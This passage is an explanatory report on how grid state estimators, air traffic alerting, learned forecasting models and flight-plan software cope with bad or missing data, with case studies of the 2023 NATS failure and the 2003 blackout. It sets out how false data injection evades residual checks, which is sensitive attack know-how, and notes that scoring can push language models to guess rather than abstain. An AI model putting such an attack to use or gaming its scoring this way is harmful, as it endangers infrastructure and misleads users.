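| 130, 130, 130, 100 | 122.5 | +7.5, +7.5, +7.5, −22.5 | An error, but the correct meter has the largest residual |

A traditional method removes the measurement with the largest residual relative to its expected spread, then repeats the calculation until the test passes. This works in the first row, but in the second row it removes the only correct reading, and the two wrong ones then agree perfectly. Engineers have developed methods for errors that reinforce one another like this, but those methods still begin by checking whether the residuals are too large, so they miss the errors in the third row, where the residuals are zero.

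Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a full network. Suppose an attacker adds an error a to the measurements, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. This error is exactly the change in the readings that would result if the state of the grid really changed by c. The least-squares estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

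(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The added terms cancel, so the residuals are the same as before. If the original measurements passed the test, the altered ones will pass too, however large c is. Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold that rejects the altered measurements also rejects the originals. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) presents the same result using a matrix that converts measurements directly into residuals and turns any error of the form Hc into zero.

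The grid operator sees a consistent but incorrect picture of the grid's condition. Failure tests that start from this picture may show that the grid could survive losing a line when it could not, or may lead the operator to correct an overload that does not exist.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of standard model networks, using the simplified equations above. In the largest network, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to alter only 10 meters to change one chosen part of the estimate by a chosen amount. If the attacker didn't care which error resulted, altering four meters at the network's weakest point was enough. With access to a random 30% of the meters, the attacker could introduce an undetectable error about 60% of the time in this network, but only about 10% of the time in a smaller one.

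Despite these figures, such an attack would be difficult because, as Liu and colleagues stress, the attacker must know the grid's configuration and change readings before they reach the estimator. The researchers did not attack a working grid. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) notes that an undetectable error generally requires coordinated changes to several measurements, although the layout of some networks means that changing only a few is enough.

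Independent faults are unlikely to produce this pattern, but a fault in something the meters share could do so more easily. In the table's third row, for instance, one program might have multiplied all three readings by the same wrong factor. Spoofed satellite signals that agree with one another mislead an aircraft's receiver in much the same way. In both cases the false data are consistent, so they pass the software's consistency checks. The same concern applies to the confidence figures that learned models calculate from their input.

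Errors that do not fit the model are easier to notice, but noticing them does not provide a correct estimate. In 2003, MISO coordinated grid reliability across part of the Midwest. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin records that on 14 August, hours before a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario, MISO's operators saw that their state estimator was not producing a correct result. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* reports that human error and the loss of a power line in a neighbouring area left the estimator unable to assess the grid for most of the next three hours.

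### What does an independent measurement change?

An independent measurement can reveal the error because it does not change with the others. In the table's last row, the fourth meter still reads 100 megawatts, and the residuals are no longer zero. But this correct reading has the largest residual, so software that discards the worst-fitting reading would remove it and return to the false estimate of 130. The extra meter exposes the error only if operators or engineers have a reason to trust it more than the other three.

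In a full network, each meter that an attacker cannot alter rules out some false estimates, because the attacker can fake only changes in the state that would not affect that meter's reading. If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, no undetectable error is possible. Otherwise, the attacker can still falsify the estimates for parts of the network that the protected meters do not cover.

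The position of a new meter matters as well as its accuracy. In some parts of a network, the program cannot estimate the state without one critical measurement. It has nothing to compare that reading with, so an error in it produces no residual. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which engineers added phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current directly, so that the program had other evidence to check the critical readings against. An ordinary fault in a critical reading could then show up in the residuals.

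Checking meter readings against other information can also limit the size of an error without ruling it out. Control centres forecast how much electricity each area will use, and *Impacts of Bad Data on the PMU based Line Outage Detection* (2015) points out that they would doubt a reading too far from the forecast. If forecasts are normally accurate to within 5%, a reading 30% above the forecast will stand out, but a false increase of 3% will not. The paper also describes a more realistic attack model, in which the attacker cannot change generator readings and can change electricity-use readings only within certain limits.

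### Why do designers suppress warnings?

If software warned the controller about every slightly doubtful measurement, most of the warnings would be false. Suppose one record in 10,000 is bad, and a test catches every bad record but also flags 1% of the good ones. A million records would include 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones. The test would give 100 true warnings and 9,999 false ones, or about 100 false warnings for each true one.

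A controller with 12 aircraft, each updated every 12 seconds, receives 3,600 position records an hour. At these rates, a false warning would appear every 100 seconds on average, and a true one about every three hours. Only about 1% of warnings would be right, and controllers might reasonably start to ignore them.

The test catches every bad record and wrongly flags only one good record in 100. But good records outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to one, so most of its warnings are false. If one record in 10 were bad, as might happen during heavy interference, the same test would give about 11 true warnings for each false one. A threshold that suits ordinary days may therefore hide useful warnings when many records are bad.

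Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they then miss more real errors. In the tracking example, raising the threshold from about 0.58 miles to 0.87 miles lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, but it also cuts the chance of catching a sudden error of 0.75 miles from about 78% to 30%.

They can also wait for the problem to repeat. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in a million tries. With 12-second updates, the warning for a lasting fault would come 24 seconds later, and a fault that cleared after two updates would never trigger one. But false alarms often come in groups, because a turning aircraft may produce several large residuals in a row, so waiting helps less than it would if they were independent. EUROCONTROL's example conflict-alert system similarly counts predicted conflicts over several cycles before it confirms an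 alert.

Conflict alerts involve the same compromise. EUROCONTROL states that they are effective only if the number of nuisance alerts stays below an acceptable level. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says it is hard to reduce false alerts while still giving timely warning of real conflicts. It adds that the alerts need special tuning for the airspace around airports, because aircraft there fly closer together and turn, climb and descend more often.

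Local traffic can make the problem much worse. A companion study from EUROCONTROL (2009) examined a military control centre at Semmerzake in Belgium, where formation flights and large numbers of primary radar tracks caused many nuisance alerts. Primary radar detects echoes rather than transponder replies. Engineers analysed the alerts, adjusted the thresholds and modelled specific solutions. EUROCONTROL's guidance includes the option of suppressing alerts for pairs that look like a formation, with similar positions, headings, speeds and heights, but two aircraft that came together by mistake might also look like this for a while.

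Engineers can easily tune a system to give too few alerts, because controllers see nuisance alerts every day and can complain about them, while a missed conflict is rare and may leave no record. EUROCONTROL's procedure partly corrects for this. Before an operational trial, engineers tune the system against serious scenarios as well as samples of ordinary traffic, but the scenarios can include only situations engineers have recorded or thought of.

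## Do learned models know when their input is bad?

A learned model usually does not detect bad input, because it has no separate step for checking it unless engineers build one around the model. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to past examples. After that, the model multiplies and adds whatever values arrive, so it produces an answer for almost any input in the right format. Conventional software at least stops or rejects a bad value when a designer has written a rule for it.

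Suppose a simple model estimates the probability that a sector will be overloaded from n, the number of aircraft heading for it:

score = 0.5 × (n − 50)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With 56 aircraft, the model gives a 95% probability of overload. If a quarter of the aircraft are missing from the data, the count n falls to 42 and the probability drops to 2%. That is a 98% probability of no overload, so the wrong answer looks more confident than the earlier, correct one. If a fault instead duplicates tracks until n reaches 500, far more aircraft than any sector could hold, the probability of overload is practically 100%. The output depends only on how far the count is above or below 50, so bad data can produce a confident answer by moving the count far from 50.

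Neural networks can also fail to signal that their input is bad. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, trained networks to forecast how many landings or take-offs an airport can handle in each 15-minute period. Each network assigns a probability to every number from zero to the airport's historical maximum, and its last step makes these probabilities add up to 1. If the weather feed failed and sent only zeros, the network would still produce a full set of probabilities, because it has no output for reporting that the weather data are wrong.

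### How does imputation hide a gap?

Most models need a number for every input, so engineers fill any gaps before the model runs, which is called imputation. The simplest method copies the last known value. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for AeroSense, a model that forecasts how many aircraft will be in the airspace around an international airport during the next 15 minutes.

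AeroSense uses radar and ADS-B data combined into one record per aircraft every four seconds. An aircraft at 240 knots covers about a quarter of a nautical mile in that time, so filling one missing record with the previous position causes little error. After a two-minute gap, the copied position would be 8 nautical miles behind the aircraft. The model receives 18 numbers for each aircraft, describing its position, its motion, the speed and altitude set on its autopilot panel, its relation to the airspace boundaries, and the time of day. None of the 18 gives the age of the others, so the model has no input that distinguishes a two-minute-old position from a current one.

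Replacing a missing value with an average can make the prediction wrong every time. Suppose an aircraft is 160 miles from a waypoint and has an airspeed of 480 knots. Half the flights on this route meet no headwind and half meet 60 knots, so software replaces a missing wind value with 30 knots. The predicted flying time is then 21.3 minutes, while the true time is either 20.0 or 22.9 minutes. In both cases the predicted position is about 10 miles off, twice the usual minimum separation.

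Multiple imputation fills the gap several times with different plausible values and keeps all the results. Here it would give a range of about 20 to 23 minutes, which at least shows that the missing wind matters. If wind data go missing mainly in storms, filling the gap with winds from ordinary days will make the range too narrow.

Engineers can also add an input that is 1 when a value is missing and 0 otherwise. The model can then learn how flights with that value missing usually behave, if the training records contain enough of them. But if values were missing in training because of random equipment failures and are missing now because of jamming, the model will apply the wrong correction.

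Missing data can reduce a model's accuracy fairly little if engineers plan for the gap. Wang and colleagues trained one version of AeroSense without the six values that describe each aircraft's relation to the airspace boundaries. Leaving them out raised the average error from 1.31 to 1.46 aircraft in the low-altitude approach region, and from 1.45 to 1.89 in the busier region around and above it. The increase was modest partly, no doubt, because the model still had each aircraft's position, from which some of the missing information could be inferred. Values that disappear after training are a different problem, because the model hasn't been trained to work without them.

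### What happened when researchers removed aircraft?

Wang and colleagues tested that problem directly. They trained AeroSense on snapshots of the airspace from March to October 2025 and kept the last 10% of the period, 22,490 snapshots, for testing. They then deleted 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the aircraft at random from the test snapshots, without retraining the model. For comparison, they ran two older designs that also take a set of aircraft as input. DeepSets processes each aircraft separately and adds up the results, while SetTransformer also calculates how the aircraft affect one another.

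With no aircraft deleted, AeroSense's average errors were the 1.31 and 1.45 aircraft given above. All three models became less accurate as more aircraft were deleted, and AeroSense had the lowest error at every deletion rate.

The researchers also deleted aircraft from only one area at a time. Gaps inside the controlled area increased AeroSense's error substantially more than gaps in the surrounding 100 kilometres, and the way they count traffic probably explains much of the difference. An aircraft counts if it is in the controlled area at any point in the next 15 minutes, so one already inside is almost certain to count, while one outside may never enter.

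The forecasts got worse without any sign of greater uncertainty. AeroSense outputs one number for each of two regions, with no range around either, so the output could not have shown more uncertainty even if something in the calculation had changed.

A deleted aircraft also leaves no empty space in the input. If 40 aircraft are present and eight are missing from the data, the model receives the same input as if only the other 32 were there. AeroSense adds up the contributions of all the aircraft, so its forecast will probably be too low. Training cannot teach a model to distinguish these two situations from one snapshot. The model would need other information, such as flight plans or the previous snapshot. A comparison with the previous minute would show eight aircraft vanishing at once, but AeroSense does not use past snapshots, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage because it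 simplifies live use.

In a separate test, the researchers kept every aircraft but added random noise to eight of each aircraft's 18 values. The largest noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 times each value's normal spread. All three models' errors grew with the noise, and AeroSense's again grew least.

This test may have been too easy. The eight values appear to be the position, motion and autopilot settings, because the software puts those on a common scale before adding noise. The model also receives each aircraft's distance from the boundaries and whether it is heading towards the region, which the software calculates from position and motion. A real position error would corrupt these inputs too. If they stayed correct in this test, the model still had some of the information that the noise was supposed to corrupt.

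The random deletions were also milder than a real failure because they thinned the traffic evenly, whereas jamming tends to remove neighbouring aircraft together. Wang and colleagues call their changes controlled stress tests and don't claim to have simulated particular surveillance failures.

AeroSense also runs live at the airport, where it supplements other information. On 4 June 2026, without any retraining, it made a forecast every minute, with average errors of 1.20 and 1.46 aircraft. These are close to the errors on the 2025 test data, so seven months of change had barely affected its accuracy, at least on that day.

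The live version warns staff when the forecast for the busier region exceeds 50 aircraft. On the test day, 71% of these warnings were right, and they covered 79% of the periods that were that busy. A small gap in the data could prevent a warning. For example, if complete data would give a forecast of 52, but 5% of the aircraft are missing and the forecast falls in proportion, it drops to 49.4 and no warning appears.

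### Can a model separate noise from its own ignorance?

Two aircraft of the same type may climb at different rates after the same instruction. Statisticians call this variation aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and it would remain however well engineers built the model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data included few flights in strong winds. More training data would reduce epistemic uncertainty but not noise.

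Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, built a simulator of the airspace controlled from NATS's London Area Control Centre, where researchers can train and test AI agents. They attribute the unpredictability of flight paths to both kinds of uncertainty, and say the causes include local weather, aircraft mass, operating procedures and pilots' intentions. To reproduce this unpredictability, the simulator draws each aircraft's speeds and climb performance from patterns in past flights. It also gives the agents a forecast wind but not the "true" wind that moves the aircraft.

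Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on what information the model receives. For example, a tool that never receives an aircraft's mass can only treat differences in climb caused by mass as noise. The airline knows the mass fairly well before departure, and sending it to the tool would remove much of that noise. Missing data can have the opposite effect, leaving the model to guess what it could otherwise have calculated.

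Engineers can train a single model to give a spread as well as a forecast, such as 40 aircraft with a standard deviation of 3. The spread describes noise quite well where the training data are plentiful. But the same arithmetic produces both, so on an unfamiliar input the spread may be just as wrong as the forecast.

An ensemble is a way to estimate the ignorance. Engineers train several models on the same task, each from a different random starting point or on a different sample of the records, and see how much they disagree. The models should agree where the data gave them plenty of guidance and differ where it gave them little. The two sources of uncertainty then add up:

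total variance = average of the models' own variances + variance of their forecasts

The table shows five imaginary models, each of which gives its forecast a standard deviation of 3.

| Input | Forecasts | Standard deviation between models | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar traffic, 40 aircraft | 40, 41, 40, 39, 40 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Unfamiliar traffic | 30, 52, 41, 35, 47 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
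| Familiar traffic, 8 of 40 aircraft missing | 32, 33, 32, 31, 32 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

In the second row, the ensemble's disagreement is a useful warning. In the third row, all five models receive the same incomplete data, which looks like an ordinary quieter period, so they agree on a forecast that is about eight too low. Ensembles measure whether the training data determined the answer for a given input, but they don't check that the input matches the real traffic. Models can also agree on a wrong answer when they share a design or a gap in their training records.

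AeroSense takes less than a thousandth of a second per forecast on one graphics card, so running five copies would be easy. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work on flight delays that used a method requiring less computation. It randomly switches off parts of a single network on each run and measures how much the answers vary.

### Can software detect an unfamiliar input?

Another approach checks whether the input resembles the training data, regardless of the model's answer. Software measures how far the new input is from the training data and flags it if the distance exceeds a limit. The residual tests in tracking software are similar, but they compare the input with a prediction for one aircraft instead of a large set of past records.

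The check is most useful when each value is normal by itself but the combination is odd. Suppose aircraft at higher altitudes normally fly faster, with a correlation r of 0.9. One aircraft's altitude is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and its speed is 1.5 below. A simple range check would accept both values. A common measure of distance, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, allows for the correlation:

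d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

For the slow, high aircraft, x = 1.5 and y = −1.5, which gives a d of 6.7. If its speed were also 1.5 standard deviations above average, d would be only 1.5. If the values were normally distributed, about 99% of training flights would have a d below 3, so this aircraft stands out clearly.

The method can detect bad data only if they look different from good data. A spoofed position on a normal route will pass, and so will the 32 aircraft left in AeroSense's snapshot, because each of them is real and 32 may be an ordinary number. A detector that also uses the time of day might flag 32 as unusually low for a busy morning hour, but it would then flag genuinely quiet mornings as well.

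The training records may also contain the fault. If an airport's data had a blind spot for the whole training period, aircraft disappearing there would look normal to the detector. An input can also be unfamiliar but correct, as on the first day of a new route layout. The detector can alert engineers that an input is unlike the training data, but someone still has to find out whether the input is wrong.

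### Does a 90% interval contain the truth 90% of the time?

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. The capacity forecasts by Wu and colleagues fell far short of this even without faults deliberately added to the data.

Wu and colleagues used 2019 data from 30 large US airports, with separate networks for arrivals and departures at each. The inputs were the runways in use and the weather. On average, with each airport weighted equally, the 90% intervals contained the estimated capacity only 62% of the time for arrivals and 63% for departures. Coverage was 38% for departures from Salt Lake City, and only one of the 60 networks, for arrivals at Memphis, reached 90%. Intervals that miss this often are too narrow, which is normally called overconfidence, although Wu and colleagues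 call it "underconfidence".

The intervals for departures from Detroit were wide, covering an average of about 20 possible capacities for each quarter-hour, but they still missed the actual capacity about one time in five.

Part of the shortfall may come from the "true" values themselves, since nobody can observe an airport's capacity when it has room to spare. The researchers therefore kept only periods when the airport seemed full, about a quarter of the total. One sign they accepted was an airport handling no more than 80% of its scheduled flights. But a storm elsewhere could also cause this by delaying flights before they arrived, and the records would then show a low capacity at an airport that had plenty. A long gap between training and testing does not explain the shortfall, because in each quarter of the year the researchers trained on the first ten weeks and tested on the twelfth.

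Conformal prediction can correct intervals that are too narrow. Engineers keep some past cases out of training and measure the model's error on each. With 99 such cases, they sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest as the margin. If that error is three aircraft, every new forecast gets an interval of plus or minus three.

The method works even if the model is poor, because a poor model gets a wide margin. It assumes that the new case is drawn from the same mix as the old ones, in no special order, which statisticians call exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A data fault breaks exchangeability. If eight of 40 aircraft are missing from the data, the interval may be 32 plus or minus three, as narrow as it would be with complete data.

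Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose 5% of flights lack wind data:

| Flights | Share of flights | Intervals that contain the true value | Misses per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wind data | 95% | 92.1% | about 750 |
| Without wind data | 5% | 50% | 250 |
| All | 100% | 90.0% | about 1,000 |

Overall, the intervals achieve exactly the coverage the engineers promised, but those for flights without wind data contain the true value only about half the time. These flights make up 5% of the total and account for a quarter of the misses. If a failed wind feed raised their share to 40%, overall coverage would fall from about 90% to about 75%, even if coverage within each group stayed the same.

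Engineers can set a separate margin for flights without wind data. For a 90% interval they need at least nine past flights of this kind, and with only nine, the margin has to be the largest of their errors. They also need to know which flights lacked the data. If software filled in the missing winds without recording it, engineers can't tell the two groups apart, and the average hides the poor coverage.

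Some versions of the method can adapt to changing conditions by widening the margin after recent misses. They need the true value soon after each forecast. For a 15-minute traffic forecast, the count treated as true normally comes from the same surveillance as the input. If the same eight aircraft are missing from both, a forecast of 32 will appear correct and the margin will stay the same.

### Planning for a forecast that may be wrong

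When air traffic managers expect an airport to lose capacity, they may hold flights bound for it at their departure airports, because waiting in the air typically costs 1.2 to 3 times as much as waiting on the ground. Wu and colleagues compared ways of setting these ground delays when the capacity forecast may be wrong.

Suppose 30 flights are due to land in an hour, and the airport will be able to take either 30 or 20 of them. Each flight held on the ground adds a penalty of one unit, and each flight that has to wait in the air adds three. The forecast gives the lower capacity a 20% chance, but the real chance is 40%.

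| Plan | Expected cost if the chance is 20% | Expected cost if the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold no flights | 6 | 12 |
| Hold 10 flights | 10 | 10 |

A planner who trusts the forecast would hold no flights and expect a cost of 6. A distributionally robust planner considers all probabilities within a set distance of the forecast and chooses the plan whose worst expected cost is lowest. Wu and colleagues measure that distance by how much probability has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from a capacity of 30 to a capacity of 20 is a distance of 0.2 × 10, or 2. If the planner allows for errors up to that distance, the worst case is the 40% column, and holding 10 flights is the better plan.

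Protecting against forecast error makes the result four units worse when the forecast is right and two units better when the chance is really 40%. A planner who allows for very large errors will hold flights needlessly on most days, but there is almost no benefit in allowing only for tiny ones.

Wu and colleagues tested their method by reducing airport capacities by varying amounts to simulate wrong forecasts. They report an improvement of up to 15.6% over planning that used the predicted probabilities without adjustment, though the usual gain was presumably smaller. The method assumes that airports' capacities are independent of one another, which keeps the calculation manageable but is doubtful when one storm or faulty weather feed affects several airports at once.

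The planner does not need to detect that the forecast is wrong, which is useful when a fault leaves no trace. But it protects only against errors up to about the size that someone chose beforehand. If missing weather data made a thunderstorm look like a clear day, the true probabilities could differ from the forecast by far more than that.

### Can a language model decline to answer?

Unlike AeroSense, a language model can output any sentence, including "the descent rate is missing". Declining to answer for lack of information is called abstention. Suppose someone asks how long an aircraft will take to descend from 34,000 to 10,000 feet without giving its descent rate. At 2,000 feet per minute the answer is 12 minutes, and at 1,500 it is 16. A model that replies "12 minutes" has filled the gap with an assumption, much as imputation does, and its fluent explanation may make the assumption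 harder to notice.

The way developers score answers can encourage models to guess rather than abstain. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model trained to maximise its score should therefore always guess. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

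A fair test of abstention must include both complete and incomplete questions, because a model that always declined would get every incomplete question right and still be useless. The test must also check whether the model names the missing fact, because a controller can't tell what to look up from a general remark that conditions may vary.

Written questions with a missing premise differ from controller tasks because the model can find the gap in the text and nobody has to act within seconds. In a working tool, other software may already have filled the gap. If it inserts a default descent rate of 2,000 feet per minute before the question reaches the language model, the question is complete, and even a model that abstains exactly when a premise is missing would answer "12 minutes".

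## What happened when real systems received bad data?

Failures in different industries are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: which data were wrong or missing, what the software did with them, what the controllers saw, and what limited the harm. The failure of NATS's flight-plan conversion program on 28 August 2023 has an unusually full public record, because both NATS and an independent panel investigated it. The panel reported in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

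### One flight plan and two places called DVL

The flight plan that stopped the program was valid. It followed the international format, and EUROCONTROL's computer had accepted it. The trouble came from two navigation points on the route that shared the short code DVL. One was Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other was Deauville in northern France, about 4,000 nautical miles away. The panel estimates that more than 3,000 points worldwide share a code with another point. International standards keep such pairs far apart to avoid confusion.

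The file that reached NATS contained two versions of the route. One was the airline's own plan, and the other was a longer list to which EUROCONTROL's computer had added further points. These are the points that mattered, in the order of the flight:

| Version of the route | Relevant points |
|---|---|
| Airline's plan | DVL (Devil's Lake), APSOV |
| EUROCONTROL's longer list | DVL (Devil's Lake), APSOV, SITET, ETRAT, DVL (Deauville) |

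To extract the UK part of the route, the program took the entry and exit points from the longer list and looked for them in the airline's plan. It found the entry point, APSOV. The exit point, SITET, was missing from the airline's plan, which the rules permit, so the program tried the next point on the longer list, ETRAT, which was also missing. The next point was DVL, meaning Deauville. The program found "DVL" in the airline's plan and accepted it as the exit, although there it meant Devil's Lake.

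This put the aircraft's exit point from UK airspace over North Dakota, which it would reach hours before its entry point. The program could not extract a route between two points in that order. It raised a critical exception, a last-resort error after which a program cannot continue, and disconnected itself from the system that supplies controllers with flight data.

NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold for this to happen; otherwise, the program would have processed the plan normally. For example, the airline's plan had to include the first DVL but leave out both the second DVL and the real exit point.

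A rule to ignore any matching name before the entry point would have prevented the error. NATS had described this logic in a guide for the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, but had not made every step a formal requirement, and the manufacturer left the rule out of the code by mistake. Testers checked the program's results on large volumes of past and simulated flight plans, but their formal tests did not include this combination, so the missing rule did not affect the results they saw.

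### Why did the restart take almost six hours?

The backup took over immediately, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software. It could therefore protect NATS against an equipment failure, but not against a plan that the software mishandled. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several supposedly separate protections.

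Restarting the program did not help either. A separate message switch sends it flight plans and keeps each one at the front of a queue until the program confirms that it has finished. The program had stopped before confirming the troublesome plan, so each time engineers restored the connection, the switch sent that plan again and the program stopped again. The engineers had set up a second queue for new messages, but they did not know that the plan was still in the first. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's panel, both the switch and the program worked as designed.

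The program's basic log did not describe the problem. At 12:26, almost four hours into the failure, NATS's staff requested more detailed logs. Their design expert found the relevant error message in them but had not seen it before, and called the manufacturer.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives, and both copies of the program stop |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software |
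| 10:12 | NATS decides that a specialist must come in to restart the hardware |
| 11:00 | NATS limits traffic to 360 flights per hour, about 75% of expected demand |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights per hour |
| 12:32 | The stored flight plans run out |
| 12:39 | NATS contacts the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells staff how to isolate the plan |
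| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights per hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

NATS took more than four hours to ask the manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer then found a remedy in about 20 minutes. NATS engineers were following the procedure, which took them through three levels of in-house support before they contacted the manufacturer. It was also a public holiday, so the specialist was on call at home and had to drive in.

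If NATS had called the manufacturer at 10:12, when the first remedies had failed, and the later steps had taken just as long, automatic processing would have resumed at about noon, half an hour before the stored plans ran out. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the manufacturer said the NATS engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes.

Controllers continued to see flight data during the failure, first from stored plans and then from what staff typed in. The danger was that an aircraft might call a controller who had no data on it and who would then have had to enter its details while keeping all the other aircraft apart. The centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, and staff could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. They gave priority to changes affecting aircraft already in the air.

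The restrictions kept new traffic roughly in line with what the staff could enter. The lowest limit, 30 flights an hour, was about 6% of the demand NATS had expected when it set the first limit. The limits did not apply to aircraft already flying or departing from outside Europe and its neighbours, so the controllers' total traffic was higher than the limits. NATS later examined radar data, safety reports and safety-net records from 08:32 to 17:00 and found no safety event caused by the failure.

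Travellers bore most of the harm from the failure, which affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and 95,000 were delayed by over three hours. The panel estimates the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which about £65 million fell on airlines. The passengers' share is uncertain, partly because airlines declined to help the panel survey them.

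NATS calculated that keeping specialists on site at all times would take 102 more engineers, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. Over five years, slightly longer than the program had been in service when it failed, the engineers would have cost £58 million to £85 million. That is nearly as much as the failure did, and they would have shortened the failure but not prevented it. The panel accepted that permanent cover might not be worth the money but recommended matching the engineers' hours to the busiest periods.

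### Was stopping the right response?

NATS maintains that the program "acted as it should", because stopping kept the wrong route away from controllers.

NATS told the panel that the program could not hand the plan over to staff because the error came before it had completed the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. NATS also said that the program could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many, and that processing the next plan might have sent wrong data to a controller. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones amend earlier ones and an amendment may be useless without the original.

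These are good reasons to stop a program that cannot isolate a fault, but they do not justify designing the program that way. Losing the one original message would have affected one flight, which staff could have entered by hand, as they did on ordinary days for the few plans that the software rejected. After long discussions with NATS, the panel still held that the design should have dealt better with such a plan, for instance by setting it aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had already stopped the main program. NATS (2023) had conceded in a preliminary report, a week after the failure, that it would have been better to identify and remove the one message.

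Stopping also carries a safety risk, because staff must then enter flight plans manually. When the panel asked about employing many more people to do this, NATS replied that manual entry on that scale would cause more errors and an unacceptable risk. On 28 August, traffic restrictions kept the number of manual entries small, so safety depended on cutting traffic as well as on the program stopping.

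Tests that NATS ran in June 2024 weakened its case further by showing that setting aside a single bad plan was practical. The original 2018 version of the program contained the same search error, but a check later in the processing would have detected that the resulting route made no sense. The program would then have sent the plan to staff and continued with the others. In 2021 the manufacturer rewrote much of the software to suit a new route structure in airspace controlled from Prestwick, in Scotland, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not notice that it was missing.

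In an addendum to its report, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) panel accepted that a customer cannot reasonably be expected to test a supplier's code, but it still wanted NATS to review how it makes sure that suppliers test enough. The CAA, which regulates NATS, had not audited the 2018 software or the 2021 rewrite because it considered them unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. There were no safety incidents on 28 August, which supports that judgement. But the CAA's criteria gave little weight to how much traffic the system could handle after a failure, and the panel recommended changing them.

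The panel and NATS also disagreed about the engineers' knowledge of how the systems fit together. NATS reported that frequent changes made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of all its systems. It classed this as a minor finding, but the panel called it major. The queue problem supports the panel's view, because engineers who knew each system separately had missed how the systems interacted.

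### What became of the recommendations?

The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, airlines, airports and the government. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) reported 32 as closed. The other two concerned NATS's plans for keeping traffic moving during a failure and a forum for senior managers from NATS and its customers. The CAA's *Addendum* (June 2026) closed both, so all 34 are now officially either "complete" or "embedded" in continuing work.

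A recommendation can have that status while work remains. The recommendation to review software assurance was marked "complete" after NATS had identified actions and agreed a timetable, with the CAA to monitor the changes later. "Embedded" covers some proposed laws that the government says it will pursue. Delivery of the recommendation on the CAA's own oversight of resilience in early 2026 depended on filling specialist vacancies.

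NATS installed a permanent correction for the DVL error in September 2023. After the 2024 tests, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) said it would work with NATS to make sure the program could keep running when an unforeseen error occurred. The published entries on software assurance and software diversity do not show whether it now can. There is some evidence that NATS now responds better to failures. The CAA credits it with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption during an incident on 30 July 2025, although it also saw room for further improvement.

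### A missing altitude, a missing power line and a missing train

On 30 April 2014, a flight plan without a usable altitude disabled the main flight-data system at the FAA's Los Angeles en route centre. The plan was for a U-2, a military reconnaissance aircraft that flies far above airliners. According to the FAA's explanation at the time, the software treated it as a low-altitude flight and began calculating how to keep it clear of all other low-altitude traffic. The calculation used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights.

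Some conflict-alert systems make a similar assumption when an altitude is missing, and will probably fail to give an alert as a result. In Los Angeles the assumption overloaded the computer, so controllers could see that the system had failed. The FAA limited the harm by stopping departures for about an hour. It later added memory to the system and required an altitude in every flight plan. Rejecting an incomplete plan at the start is much easier than recovering after the software has begun to calculate from it.

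The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 involved missing data at two organisations, one of which was MISO, the regional grid coordinator. The U.S.-Canada task force traced the first failure of MISO's state estimator to a power line in Indiana that had gone out of service. The estimator still had the line in service, so it was trying to fit correct readings, z in the equation z = Hx + e, to a table H that described the wrong network. The residuals were too large, which at least showed MISO's staff that something was wrong.

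An analyst switched off the automatic trigger that ran the estimator every few minutes so that he could correct the line's status. He made the correction but forgot to switch the trigger back on. By the time his colleagues noticed, a second line had gone out of service in Ohio, and its status had not reached the estimator either. MISO restored the estimator to normal operation only about two minutes before the blackout began to spread rapidly.

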